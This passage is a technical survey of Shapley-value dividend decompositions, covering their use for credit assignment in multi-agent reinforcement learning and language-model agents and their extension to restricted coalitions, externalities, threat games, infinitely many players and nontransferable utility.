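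Two methods from 2021 extended Shapley credits to larger problems. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) train a central network to estimate Q, then replace some agents' actions with a default and record how far the estimate falls. For each agent and time step, they average the agent's marginal contributions to five randomly chosen coalitions and train the agent's own network to predict this average. The average estimates the Shapley value if every coalition size is equally likely to be drawn, but it estimates the Banzhaf value if every coalition is equally likely.

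Li and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent for each unit. With equal armies of eight units, it won 90% of battles on average, compared with 80% for the best alternative. When the enemy had an extra unit, it won 20%, compared with 5%. On a map where each side had one especially powerful unit, it won 60%, while QMIX won 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that destroying the powerful unit mattered more than cooperation on this map.

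Their default is a vector of zeros in place of the action. If the network represents an action in the usual way, as a single 1 in a list of zeros, this default matches no action an agent can take. The credits then depend on the network's output for inputs that never occurred in training.

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) defines a coalition's worth by its best policy, so the dividends are not linear in the reward. Its algorithm learns one value per agent and adds them, as a value-decomposition network does, but multiplies the values of suboptimal actions by a learned factor. In a test with eight predators, two predators earned 10 for catching prey together, and a predator that tried alone was penalized. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty tested. The additive network also did well, which fits the calculation above, since it can choose good actions even when its values are wrong.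 On six of the harder StarCraft maps, with five training runs each, SHAQ beat every other method on five and came second on one.

The link to the Shapley value is weaker than the name suggests. When all agents act optimally, the derivation gives them equal shares of the team's value, whatever their roles. The three robots would each get 3.67 instead of their Shapley values of 6.67, 3.67 and 0.67. Wang and colleagues also claim that their payoffs lie in the core, but the condition they call convexity is, as written, only superadditivity, which the three-voter majority game satisfies even though its core is empty.

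### Newer credit rules

In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) share half of the team's value equally, like a salary, and half by the Shapley value, like a bonus. This is the egalitarian Shapley value with a weight of one half on each part, and it would give the three robots 5.17, 3.67 and 2.17. The equal half keeps training stable when estimates of individual contributions are poor. Ding and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three sets of simulated control tasks, especially for robot parts whose movements depend closely on one another.

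They also state that the rule always gives a division in the core of a convex game, which is false. In the two-player game u_1, agent 1 produces 1 alone and agent 2 adds nothing. The game is convex, and the only division in its core gives agent 1 the full 1, but the rule gives agent 1 only 3/4. A division outside the core need not harm training, since simulated agents cannot leave the team.

In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. They write the team's value in each state as a weighted sum of unanimity games and split the sum into two parts, one for coalitions made up entirely of controlled agents and one for all other coalitions. If the designer controls robots 1 and 2 but not robot 3, the first part is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 and the second is 0 + 2 + 0 −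 1 = 1.

Algorithms called Shapley Machines turn the Shapley value's axioms into rules for learning. Efficiency determines how to adjust each agent's reward, and symmetry determines the form of the agents' value functions. Linearity leads to a weighted average of estimates based on different numbers of future steps. Banzhaf Machines drop the efficiency axiom, which sometimes helped. Both versions learned faster and worked better with unfamiliar teammates than the methods they extend.

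These results do not show that the algorithms find the right dividends. The theory pairs each coalition in a growing chain with a number of steps to look ahead, but all the resulting estimates have the same expected value, which is the value of the full team. Every unanimity game is worth 1 to the full team, so the full team's value determines only the sum of the dividends.

### Dividends from vehicle trajectories

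In *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) estimate dividends from drone recordings of traffic at Swiss roundabouts. The agents are vehicles, and the task is to predict their next five positions from the last ten. For each coalition of up to three vehicles, they freeze the other vehicles, sample 2,000 episodes, and train a small network to estimate the coalition's score, which is minus its mean prediction error. They then compute the dividends from these scores by Möbius inversion. They report positive dividends for vehicles that are close together on similar paths, and negative ones for vehicles in opposite lanes or moving apart.

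This is weak evidence about how the vehicles interact, because the main text describes the pattern without giving any dividends or their margins of error. The signs of the dividends are also uncertain, because one equation defines them as parts of a coalition's energy and another computes them from the coalition's value, which is minus the energy.

The score itself could create the pattern if it averages the error over the vehicles in the coalition. If two vehicles don't affect each other and each has an error of 1, each has a worth of −1 alone and the pair also has a worth of −1, so the pair's dividend is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. With the total error instead, the pair's worth would be −2 and its dividend would be 0.

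Bouchaffra and colleagues also report that credits computed from the dividends converge faster than Shapley values estimated from random orders. But both methods estimate the same payoffs if they include coalitions of every size, so any difference can only come from sampling, the value network or leaving out the larger coalitions.

### Measurements on language-model agents

Language models now often work as agents, alone or in teams, and are usually scored by accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. So if two agents each answer 80% of questions correctly alone, the pair's dividend is at most 100 − 160 = −60 points, however well they cooperate.

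*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) instead subtracts the pair's score from the better agent's solo score. The solo agent sees the whole problem, while each member of the pair sees only part of it, so the tax measures how much the score drops when the information is divided, and is not simply a dividend with its sign reversed.

The most direct measurement of dividends is within a single agent. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The players are four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. Either the trained model or the same model before reinforcement learning writes the text for each role. They test all 16 combinations on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The value of a coalition is the accuracy when the trained model fills those roles,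 minus the accuracy when the earlier model fills all four.

For one small model, training raised accuracy from 15.8% to 45.2%. The Shapley value assigns 70% of this gain to reasoning, 17% to the answer, 7% to the decision and 6% to the query. Across all the models tested, the query's share never exceeded 16%. The dividends also show that, in small models without instruction tuning, trained reasoning and trained decisions together help more than the sum of their separate effects.

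These figures are sensitive to noise and, even more, to the scoring rule. Chandradevan and colleagues put the noise in a single accuracy at about one point. If errors are independent, the noise would be about two points in a pair's dividend, which combines four accuracies, and about four points in the dividend of all four roles, which combines 16. For a larger model, the answer role's share of the gain was 38% when answers had to match exactly but −5% under more lenient scoring, because training had mainly taught this role the right format.

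*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) likewise measures all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a language-model agent. It reports 183 violations of submodularity, where a component adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time is therefore unreliable, because a component that looks useless at first may help once others are present.

For teams of separate agents, running every coalition takes a lot of computation, and removing one agent changes what the others write. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids both problems by analysing a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the output back to the agents whose messages it depends on, and lists the minimal sets of agents that would have been enough to produce it. If agents 1 and 3 would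 have been enough, and so would agents 2 and 3, the game for that part is the glove game, u_13 + u_23 − u_123. The method adds up these games, weighted by the points for each part, and divides each dividend equally among the agents in its coalition.

In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer calls than testing every coalition, which matches the reduction from doing one run instead of seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But if all the points are positive, adding an agent can never lower a coalition's worth in the resulting game, so the method cannot give negative credit to an agent that misleads the others.

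*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents with a measure that takes less computation. It masks one worker agent's part of a run and records how far the score falls. The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is a difference reward, so if two agents can replace each other, both may get no credit.

Random sampling is more accurate when simulations take little enough compute to repeat. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates economies and markets with four language-model agents over five time steps, and treats each agent's action at each step as a player, which gives 20 players. With 1,000 samples, the estimated Shapley values typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. This accuracy applies only to the 20 Shapley values, which leave most of the game's 1,048,575 dividends undetermined.

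## What changes when coalitions are restricted, affect one another, or cannot transfer utility?

The workshop has only three players. Any group of them can form, outsiders cannot affect its earnings, and its members can pay each other freely. The table lists how changing one of these features affects the decomposition.

| Change | Vector space | Basis | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some coalitions can form | yes, one dimension per non-empty feasible coalition | unanimity games of feasible coalitions | yes |
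| Worths depend on how outsiders group themselves | yes, with more dimensions | yes, but it depends on a choice of order | yes, with the same dependence |
| Coalitions threaten each other | yes, 2^(n−1) dimensions | one game per coalition of odd size | only for odd sizes |
| Infinitely many players | yes | finite sums of unanimity games are not enough | for some games, spread over infinitely many coalitions |
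| No transferable utility | no | no | yes, in Harsanyi's solution |

### Only some coalitions can form

Suppose players 1 and 3 know each other only through player 2. If we draw the players on a line, 1–2–3, and allow only connected coalitions, then {1, 3} cannot form. The other six coalitions keep their worths, and we can still add and scale worths coalition by coalition, so the games form a vector space of dimension 6.

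For any collection of feasible coalitions, the dimension is the number of non-empty ones. Their unanimity games are a basis, because the table of ones and zeros is still triangular. The recursion for the dividends also works as before, except that it skips the missing coalitions. On the line, the grand coalition's dividend is

d(123) = 11 − 4 − 2 − 0 − 4 − 0 = 1,

so the workshop becomes 4u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_12 + u_123. The last dividend was −1 when every coalition could form. Players 1 and 3 still gain 2 from each other, but only when player 2 is there, so this gain now belongs to the coalition of all three.

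Möbius inversion now uses the order of the feasible coalitions, which changes the signs. For the grand coalition it gives

d(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(23) + v(2) = 11 − 10 − 2 + 2 = 1.

The worth of player 1 alone drops out of the dividend of {1, 2, 3} because the only feasible coalitions from {1} up to {1, 2, 3} form the chain {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}. Starting from {1}, the Möbius function is 1 at {1} and −1 at {1, 2}. Its values over the whole chain must sum to 0, so it is 0 at {1, 2, 3}.

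On a line, the dividend of each disconnected coalition passes to the smallest connected coalition containing it. On a circle, there may be no single smallest one. If four players sit in a circle, players 1 and 3 can connect through either player 2 or player 4, so the game u_13 becomes u_123 + u_134 − u_1234, which has three nonzero dividends instead of one.

Restricting which coalitions can form may or may not make the game much shorter to write down. Thirty players linked in a line have only 465 connected coalitions. If one player is instead linked to each of the other 29, who have no links among themselves, there are 536,870,941 connected coalitions.

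Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, study a different restriction, in which a player can join a coalition only if all its subordinates have joined. They want to measure how much information a set of variables gives about a target beyond what its smaller subsets give. For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, neither bit alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. The players in their game are the sets of variables, and the subordinates of a set are its subsets. Three variables give eight players, but only 19 of the 255 non-empty coalitions are feasible. Four variables give 16 players, and only 167 of the 65,535 non-empty coalitions are feasible.

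### Myerson's method

In 1977 Roger Myerson proposed another way to handle players on a network, which gives each disconnected coalition the total worth of its connected parts instead of leaving it out. On the line, players 1 and 3 work separately and earn 4 + 0 = 4, instead of the 6 they could earn by meeting. The result is an ordinary game with worths 4, 2, 0, 10, 4, 2 and 11.

The dividends of Myerson's game are the ones we found above, with a 0 for {1, 3}. In general, every disconnected coalition has a dividend of 0 in this game, because its parts gain nothing from each other. The method therefore places the six-dimensional space inside the usual seven-dimensional one.

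The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. It pays the three players 6.33, 4.33 and 0.33, compared with 6.67, 3.67 and 0.67 when everyone can meet. Player 2 earns 67 euros a week more as the go-between. Myerson proved that this is the only rule that divides the worth of each connected part among its members and gives the two players joined by any link the same gain from it. If the link between players 2 and 3 were removed, for example, the payoffs would be 6, 4 and 0, so each of those two would lose 1/3.

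If we leave out {1, 3} altogether, we could also average over orders of arrival. Players 1 and 3 cannot be the first two to arrive, which leaves four possible orders, and the average payoffs are 7.5, 3 and 0.5. Player 2, the go-between, does worse than in the unrestricted game because they can never arrive last, so they never collect the dividend of the whole group. Splitting dividends equally and averaging over orders gave the same payoffs when all coalitions could form, but here they differ by 133 euros a week for player 2. Kroupa and colleagues therefore study rules based on shares and rules based on orders as separate classes. They also point out that treating all the possible orders as equally likely is one sensible choice among others.

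### When outsiders' groupings matter

A shop's profit may depend on whether its two rivals have merged. A game that describes such a case must assign a worth to each coalition for every way the other players could group themselves. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced these games, called games in partition function form.

With three players, only single players face more than one possible grouping of the others. Each of them has two worths, each pair has one, and so does the grand coalition, for a total of 10. The numbers grow quickly, as figures from Grabisch (2010), in *The lattice of embedded subsets*, show:

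| Players | Worths without these effects | Worths with them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 151 |
| 8 | 255 | 17,007 |

These games also form a vector space, with one dimension for each worth. To define unanimity games and dividends, we must decide when one situation lies below another. Grabisch places one situation below another if merging groups turns the first into the second without removing anyone from the coalition whose worth we are considering. The basis game of a situation is worth 1 there and in every situation above it, and 0 elsewhere. These games form a basis by the usual triangular argument.

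Suppose that player 1 alone earns 4 if players 2 and 3 work separately, but only 3 if they team up and take some of player 1's customers. All other worths stay the same. In Grabisch's order, the dividend for player 1 alone when players 2 and 3 team up is 3 − 4 = −1, and the dividend of the grand coalition rises from −1 to 0.

We could also start from the case where players 2 and 3 have merged. Player 1's basic dividend is then 3, with an extra 1 if they separate. If we attach that extra 1 only to this one situation, the dividends of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and the grand coalition become 5, 3 and −2. Both sets of dividends describe the same ten worths.

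The choice also affects payoffs. If we ignore the merger and use 4 as player 1's solo worth, the Shapley values are 6.67, 3.67 and 0.67. If we account for it and use 3, they are 6.33, 3.83 and 0.83. The usual description of the Shapley value, in which players arrive in random order, leaves open whether the other two are working together when player 1 arrives first.

The axioms do not determine this either. In Grabisch's basis game for player 1 facing the merged pair {2, 3}, player 1 is worth 1 when players 2 and 3 have merged, the grand coalition is worth 1, and every other worth is 0. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts, and all three payoffs add up to 1. But no player is null, since players 2 and 3 change player 1's worth by merging. The axioms therefore allow player 1 to receive 1/3, the payoff if we assume outsiders stay separate, or 2/3, the payoff if we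 assume they merge. In an ordinary unanimity game, the same axioms determine every player's payoff.

Grabisch lists at least seven proposals for extending the Shapley value to these games and attributes their differences to the lack of an agreed order. An order would help us compute dividends, but we would still need a reason to prefer that order to others.

An ordinary additive game satisfies v(S) + v(T) = v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T). Grabisch proves that, in his own order, only the zero game satisfies the corresponding equation when there are three or more players. For example, the equation fails for three people who each earn 1 whatever happens. Player 1 facing {2, 3} is worth 1, and {1, 2} facing player 3 is worth 2, for a total of 3. The lowest situation above both is the grand coalition, which is worth 3 because it includes player 3, who is in neither of the original coalitions. The highest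 situation below both is player 1 facing two separate players, which is worth 1, so the other side of the equation is 4.

### Threats

So far we have taken worths as given. They often come from a strategic game, in which each player chooses a strategy and the choices together determine everyone's payoff. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, discuss this example, where each cell gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2:

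| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 plays down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a coalition's worth is the total it can guarantee, as in Shapley's glove market. Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing up, but player 2 can guarantee only 0 because player 1 might play down. Together they can earn 6, so the Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5.

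This calculation assumes that player 1 plays up to protect the payoff of 1 and also plays down to hurt player 2, which is impossible. Following an idea of John Nash that Harsanyi extended to more players, Kohlberg and Neyman instead use a single contest. The members of S act together to make their total payoff exceed the outsiders' total by as much as possible, and the outsiders act together to keep that difference small. The threat worth θ(S), which is not a dividend, is the difference that S can guarantee. In the example, playing down guarantees player 1 a difference of 0, while playing up gives −4 or −2, so θ(1) = 0.

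If the two players bargain under these threats, each receives half of the 6, plus or minus half of θ(1), which comes to 3 each. If nobody could make binding agreements, player 1 would play up, player 2 would play left, and they would get 1 and 5. The threat to play down therefore earns player 1 a payment of 2, even though carrying it out would leave player 1 worse off.

Now suppose player 1's payoff is lower by 1 when player 1 plays down and player 2 plays left. The guaranteed amounts do not change, so the Shapley values stay at 3.5 and 2.5. But θ(1) falls to −1, and the payoffs under the new method become 2.5 and 3.5, because this method accounts for how much a threat hurts the player who makes it.

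### The vector space of threats

Any gain for S in this contest is a loss for the outsiders. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the difference that S can guarantee is exactly the most that the outsiders must concede, so

θ(S) = −θ(N∖S),

where N∖S is the coalition of all players outside S. *Games of threats*, an earlier paper by Kohlberg and Neyman, studies all functions with this property. Sums and multiples keep the property, so these functions form a vector space. We can choose one number for each way of splitting the players into two sides, counting everyone against nobody as one way. The dimension is therefore 2^(n−1), or 4 for three players. These functions are usually not cooperative games, because θ(∅) = −θ(N) need not be 0.

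In the workshop, outsiders cannot affect a coalition's earnings, so θ(S) is simply v(S) − v(N∖S):

| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ(S) | 2 | −4 | −10 | 10 | 4 | −2 | 11 |

To find a basis, we can apply the same subtraction to the unanimity games. Let t_T(S) = u_T(S) − u_T(N∖S). This is 1 if all of T is in S, −1 if none of it is, and 0 if T is divided. For a pair, t_12 is the average of t_1 and t_2. More generally, if T has even size, t_T is a combination of the games for smaller coalitions. The games t_T for coalitions of odd size form a basis. To see this, we write them in terms of Walsh functions. Replacing S by N∖S changes the sign of every factor of χ_T, so χ_T itself changes sign, as required, exactly when T has odd size. For each such T, t_T is a nonzero multiple of χ_T plus terms for smaller coalitions.

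For the workshop, replacing each pair's term by the average of its members' terms gives

θ = 7t_1 + 4t_2 + t_3 − t_123.

The single players' terms now include the dividends of 4 for {1, 2} and 2 for {1, 3}, so we cannot recover those dividends from θ. We can still recover the Shapley value, which is 7 − 1/3 = 20/3 for player 1, as before.

*Games of threats* proves that versions of the four Shapley axioms determine a unique payoff rule on this space. To compute a player's payoff, we average θ(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain the player, then average the results over all sizes. For player 1, the averages are 2 for size one, (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for size two and 11 for size three, and their mean is again 20/3.

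For strategic games, Kohlberg and Neyman prove uniqueness with one more axiom, balanced threats, under which everyone receives 0 if θ(S) = 0 for every coalition S. Additivity in their theorem applies to two unrelated games that the players play side by side. If players had to make the same choices in both games, the threat worths would not generally add, because the best threat in one game might be a poor one in the other.

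### Cooperation plus competition

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai reached the two-player formula by splitting the strategic game itself. If the payoffs in a cell are A and B, we can write

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 + (B − A)/2.

The first terms form a game in which both players want the same thing, and the last terms form one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. In the example above, the best cell of the common game gives 3 to each player and the competitive game gives 0, so each gets 3. Kalai and Kalai call the result the coco value, short for "cooperative–competitive". According to Kohlberg and Neyman, Shapley published the same formula in 1984.

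The split also works for more players. A game with three players, whose payoffs are A, B and C, splits into one common game that pays each player (A + B + C)/3 and three contests of one player against the other two. In the contest of player 1 against the others, player 1 gets (A − B − C)/3 and each opponent gets (B + C − A)/6. When we add player 1's payoffs from all four games, B and C cancel and A remains. In general, there is one game for each division of the players into two sides, which makes 2^(n−1) games, the dimension of the space of threats. Solving each game separately and adding the results gives Kohlberg and Neyman's payoffs.

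Kalai and Kalai's axioms do not extend easily to games with three or more players. One axiom requires that a player who earns more than the other in every cell of the payoff matrix also ends up with more. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this requirement unreasonable when there are more than two players.

A more practical worry is that the coco value rewards players for being able to hurt others, which gives them a reason to look for better threats. If players care about each other, their payoffs should already reflect this, so hurting someone is worse for the player who does it. But when players are indifferent to each other, the coco value may predict well what they would agree to if they could make binding threats, yet not be a good rule for an institution to adopt.

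### Infinitely many players

Economists often model a large market or electorate as a continuum of players, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Let the players be the points between 0 and 1, and let a coalition's worth be the square of its length, so that half of the players earn 1/4. Every finite coalition has length 0 and earns nothing. A weighted sum of finitely many unanimity games assigns only finitely many worths, but coalitions in this game have every worth from 0 to 1, so no such sum equals it.

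We can still write the game as an average of the unanimity games u_xy over all pairs of players x and y, because the chance that two players drawn independently at random both belong to S is the square of S's length. Each pair has zero weight, but a set of pairs can have positive weight, just as a point on a ruler has no length but an interval does.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1995 which games have such a description. We divide the players into finitely many groups, treat each group as one player, and add up the absolute values of the dividends. The game has such a description if these sums stay below some fixed limit, however finely we divide the players. In the example above, the sum is always 1. Equivalently, the game is the difference between two games that are positive for every division into groups.

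Majority voting does not qualify, because the sum of its absolute dividends grows without limit as the number of equal groups of voters increases. The sum is 3 + 2 = 5 with three groups, 31 with five, and 209 with seven.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's weights also have to be more general than ordinary probabilities. Suppose there is a player for each whole number, and a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all but finitely many players and 0 otherwise. This is not the unanimity game of any single team, because a coalition worth 1 is still worth 1 after losing any one player. If we remove players 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, the remaining players are always worth 1, so the teams they contain always have a total weight of 1. But every non-empty team eventually loses a member. If the weights were countably additive, as ordinary probabilities are, the total weight of the remaining teams would have to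 approach 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require weights to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets of teams.

In 1996 Massimo Marinacci kept countable additivity and enlarged the set of building blocks instead. The new blocks are games in which the successful coalitions form a filter. In a filter, any coalition containing a successful one is successful, and so is the overlap of any two successful ones. The coalitions containing a fixed team T form a filter, so the unanimity games are included. The coalitions that lack only finitely many players also form one, so the game in the last paragraph is now a building block too. The limit on the sums of dividends is still necessary.

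Most work on payoffs in games with a continuum of players does not use dividends. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, explains that no payoff rule satisfies the usual requirements on the space of all such games, so researchers look for smaller spaces on which one exists. One such space includes majority voting, even though its dividends have no limit. In that game, the rule gives each group of voters its share of the votes.

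The usual method averages a group's marginal contribution to perfect samples of the population, which correspond to the diagonal of the multilinear extension. In the squared-length game, adding a small group of length ε to a sample with a fraction t of all players raises the worth by about 2tε, which averages to ε over t from 0 to 1. Splitting each pair's weight equally gives the same answer, since each of the two random players is in the group with probability ε.

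### When utility is not transferable

Without transferable utility, each coalition S has a set V(S) of possible payoff lists instead of a worth. If players 1 and 2 can reach any payoffs that add up to at most 10, their set contains the same information as the worth v(12) = 10 in a game with transferable utility. Sets that aren't defined by a limit on the total payoff can't be summarized by a single worth in this way.

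We can add two sets of payoff lists by adding every list in one to every list in the other, but we cannot always undo the addition. Let W contain all payoff lists up to (5, 5), and let W′ contain all those up to (8, 2). If we add the set of all lists with a sum of at most 0 to either one, we get the set of all lists with a sum of at most 10. In a vector space, subtracting the added set would recover the original set, but that is impossible here because W and W′ give the same result. The games therefore do not form a vector space and have no basis in the earlier sense.

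Harsanyi's solution keeps the dividends by building them into the payoffs. In Hart's formulation, each player i has a positive weight w_i, and each coalition T has a number h(T) that it pays to every member. The payoff x_i(S) that player i would receive in coalition S satisfies

w_i · x_i(S) = Σ h(T), summed over all T ⊆ S that contain i.

Given the weights, we can find these numbers with the usual recursion, starting from the smallest coalitions. For each coalition S, we choose h(S) so that the payoffs lie on the boundary of V(S), where no other payoffs in V(S) would make every member better off. The weights must also be such that the grand coalition's final payoffs give the highest weighted sum in V(N).

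For example, suppose that players 1 and 2 earn 4 and 2 alone, as in the workshop, but player 1 must give up two units for player 2 to gain one. Together they can reach any payoffs with x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 14, so the weights are 1 and 2. In weighted units, each player has 4 alone and they have 14 together. The pair's dividend is therefore 14 − 4 − 4 = 6, and each player gets half of it, for a weighted total of 4 + 3 = 7. Dividing by the weights gives payoffs of 7 and 7/2 = 3.5.

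The weights are hypothetical exchange rates for comparing the players' gains, and they must match the rate at which the players could actually trade payoffs at the final division. If the feasible set is curved, this rate changes from point to point, so we have to find weights and payoffs that agree with each other. The numbers h(T) are not coordinates of the game, because a game may have more than one such solution and because the numbers determine only one point in each set V(S), which is not enough to rebuild the game.

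### Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's alternative

Shapley proposed a simpler method in 1969. We again choose weights, but each coalition's worth is now the largest weighted sum of payoffs that its members can reach. We then compute the ordinary Shapley value of this game and require only that the grand coalition can achieve the resulting payoffs.

An example that Alvin Roth published in 1980 shows the difference. Nobody earns anything alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 0.5 each. If either of them works with player 3 instead, that player gets 0.1 and player 3 gets 0.9. All three together can only choose one of these pairs, possibly by lottery. With equal weights, the two methods give:

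| Coalition | Harsanyi: paid to each member | Shapley: worth | Shapley: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 123 | −0.133 | 1 | −2 |

Shapley's method turns the example into the three-voter majority game and gives each player 1/3. Roth objected that players 1 and 2 have no reason to involve player 3, since each gets five times as much by joining the other as by joining player 3. He expected the payoffs to be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Harsanyi's solution comes much closer to this, with 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and a similar one by Wayne Shafer, and concluded that the difficulties disappear.

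Shapley's method goes wrong here because it treats player 3 as able to transfer part of the 0.9 to player 1. Harsanyi's solution uses only payoffs the pair can reach, but it gives each member 0.1, although player 3 could have 0.9 without reducing player 1's payoff. Equal dividends are harder to justify when giving one member less doesn't give the other more, as here.

Despite these differences, almost the same axioms lead to both methods. Robert Aumann found axioms for Shapley's method, and Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, showed that formally identical axioms determine Harsanyi's. Both sets specify the payoffs in unanimity games and keep a limited form of additivity, which applies only if the sum of two solutions is efficient in the combined game. But Aumann's axioms concern one list of payoffs, for the grand coalition, while Hart's concern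 a list for every coalition.

Hart infers that smaller coalitions matter more in Harsanyi's solution, and conjectures that Shapley's method may suit games with many players better.
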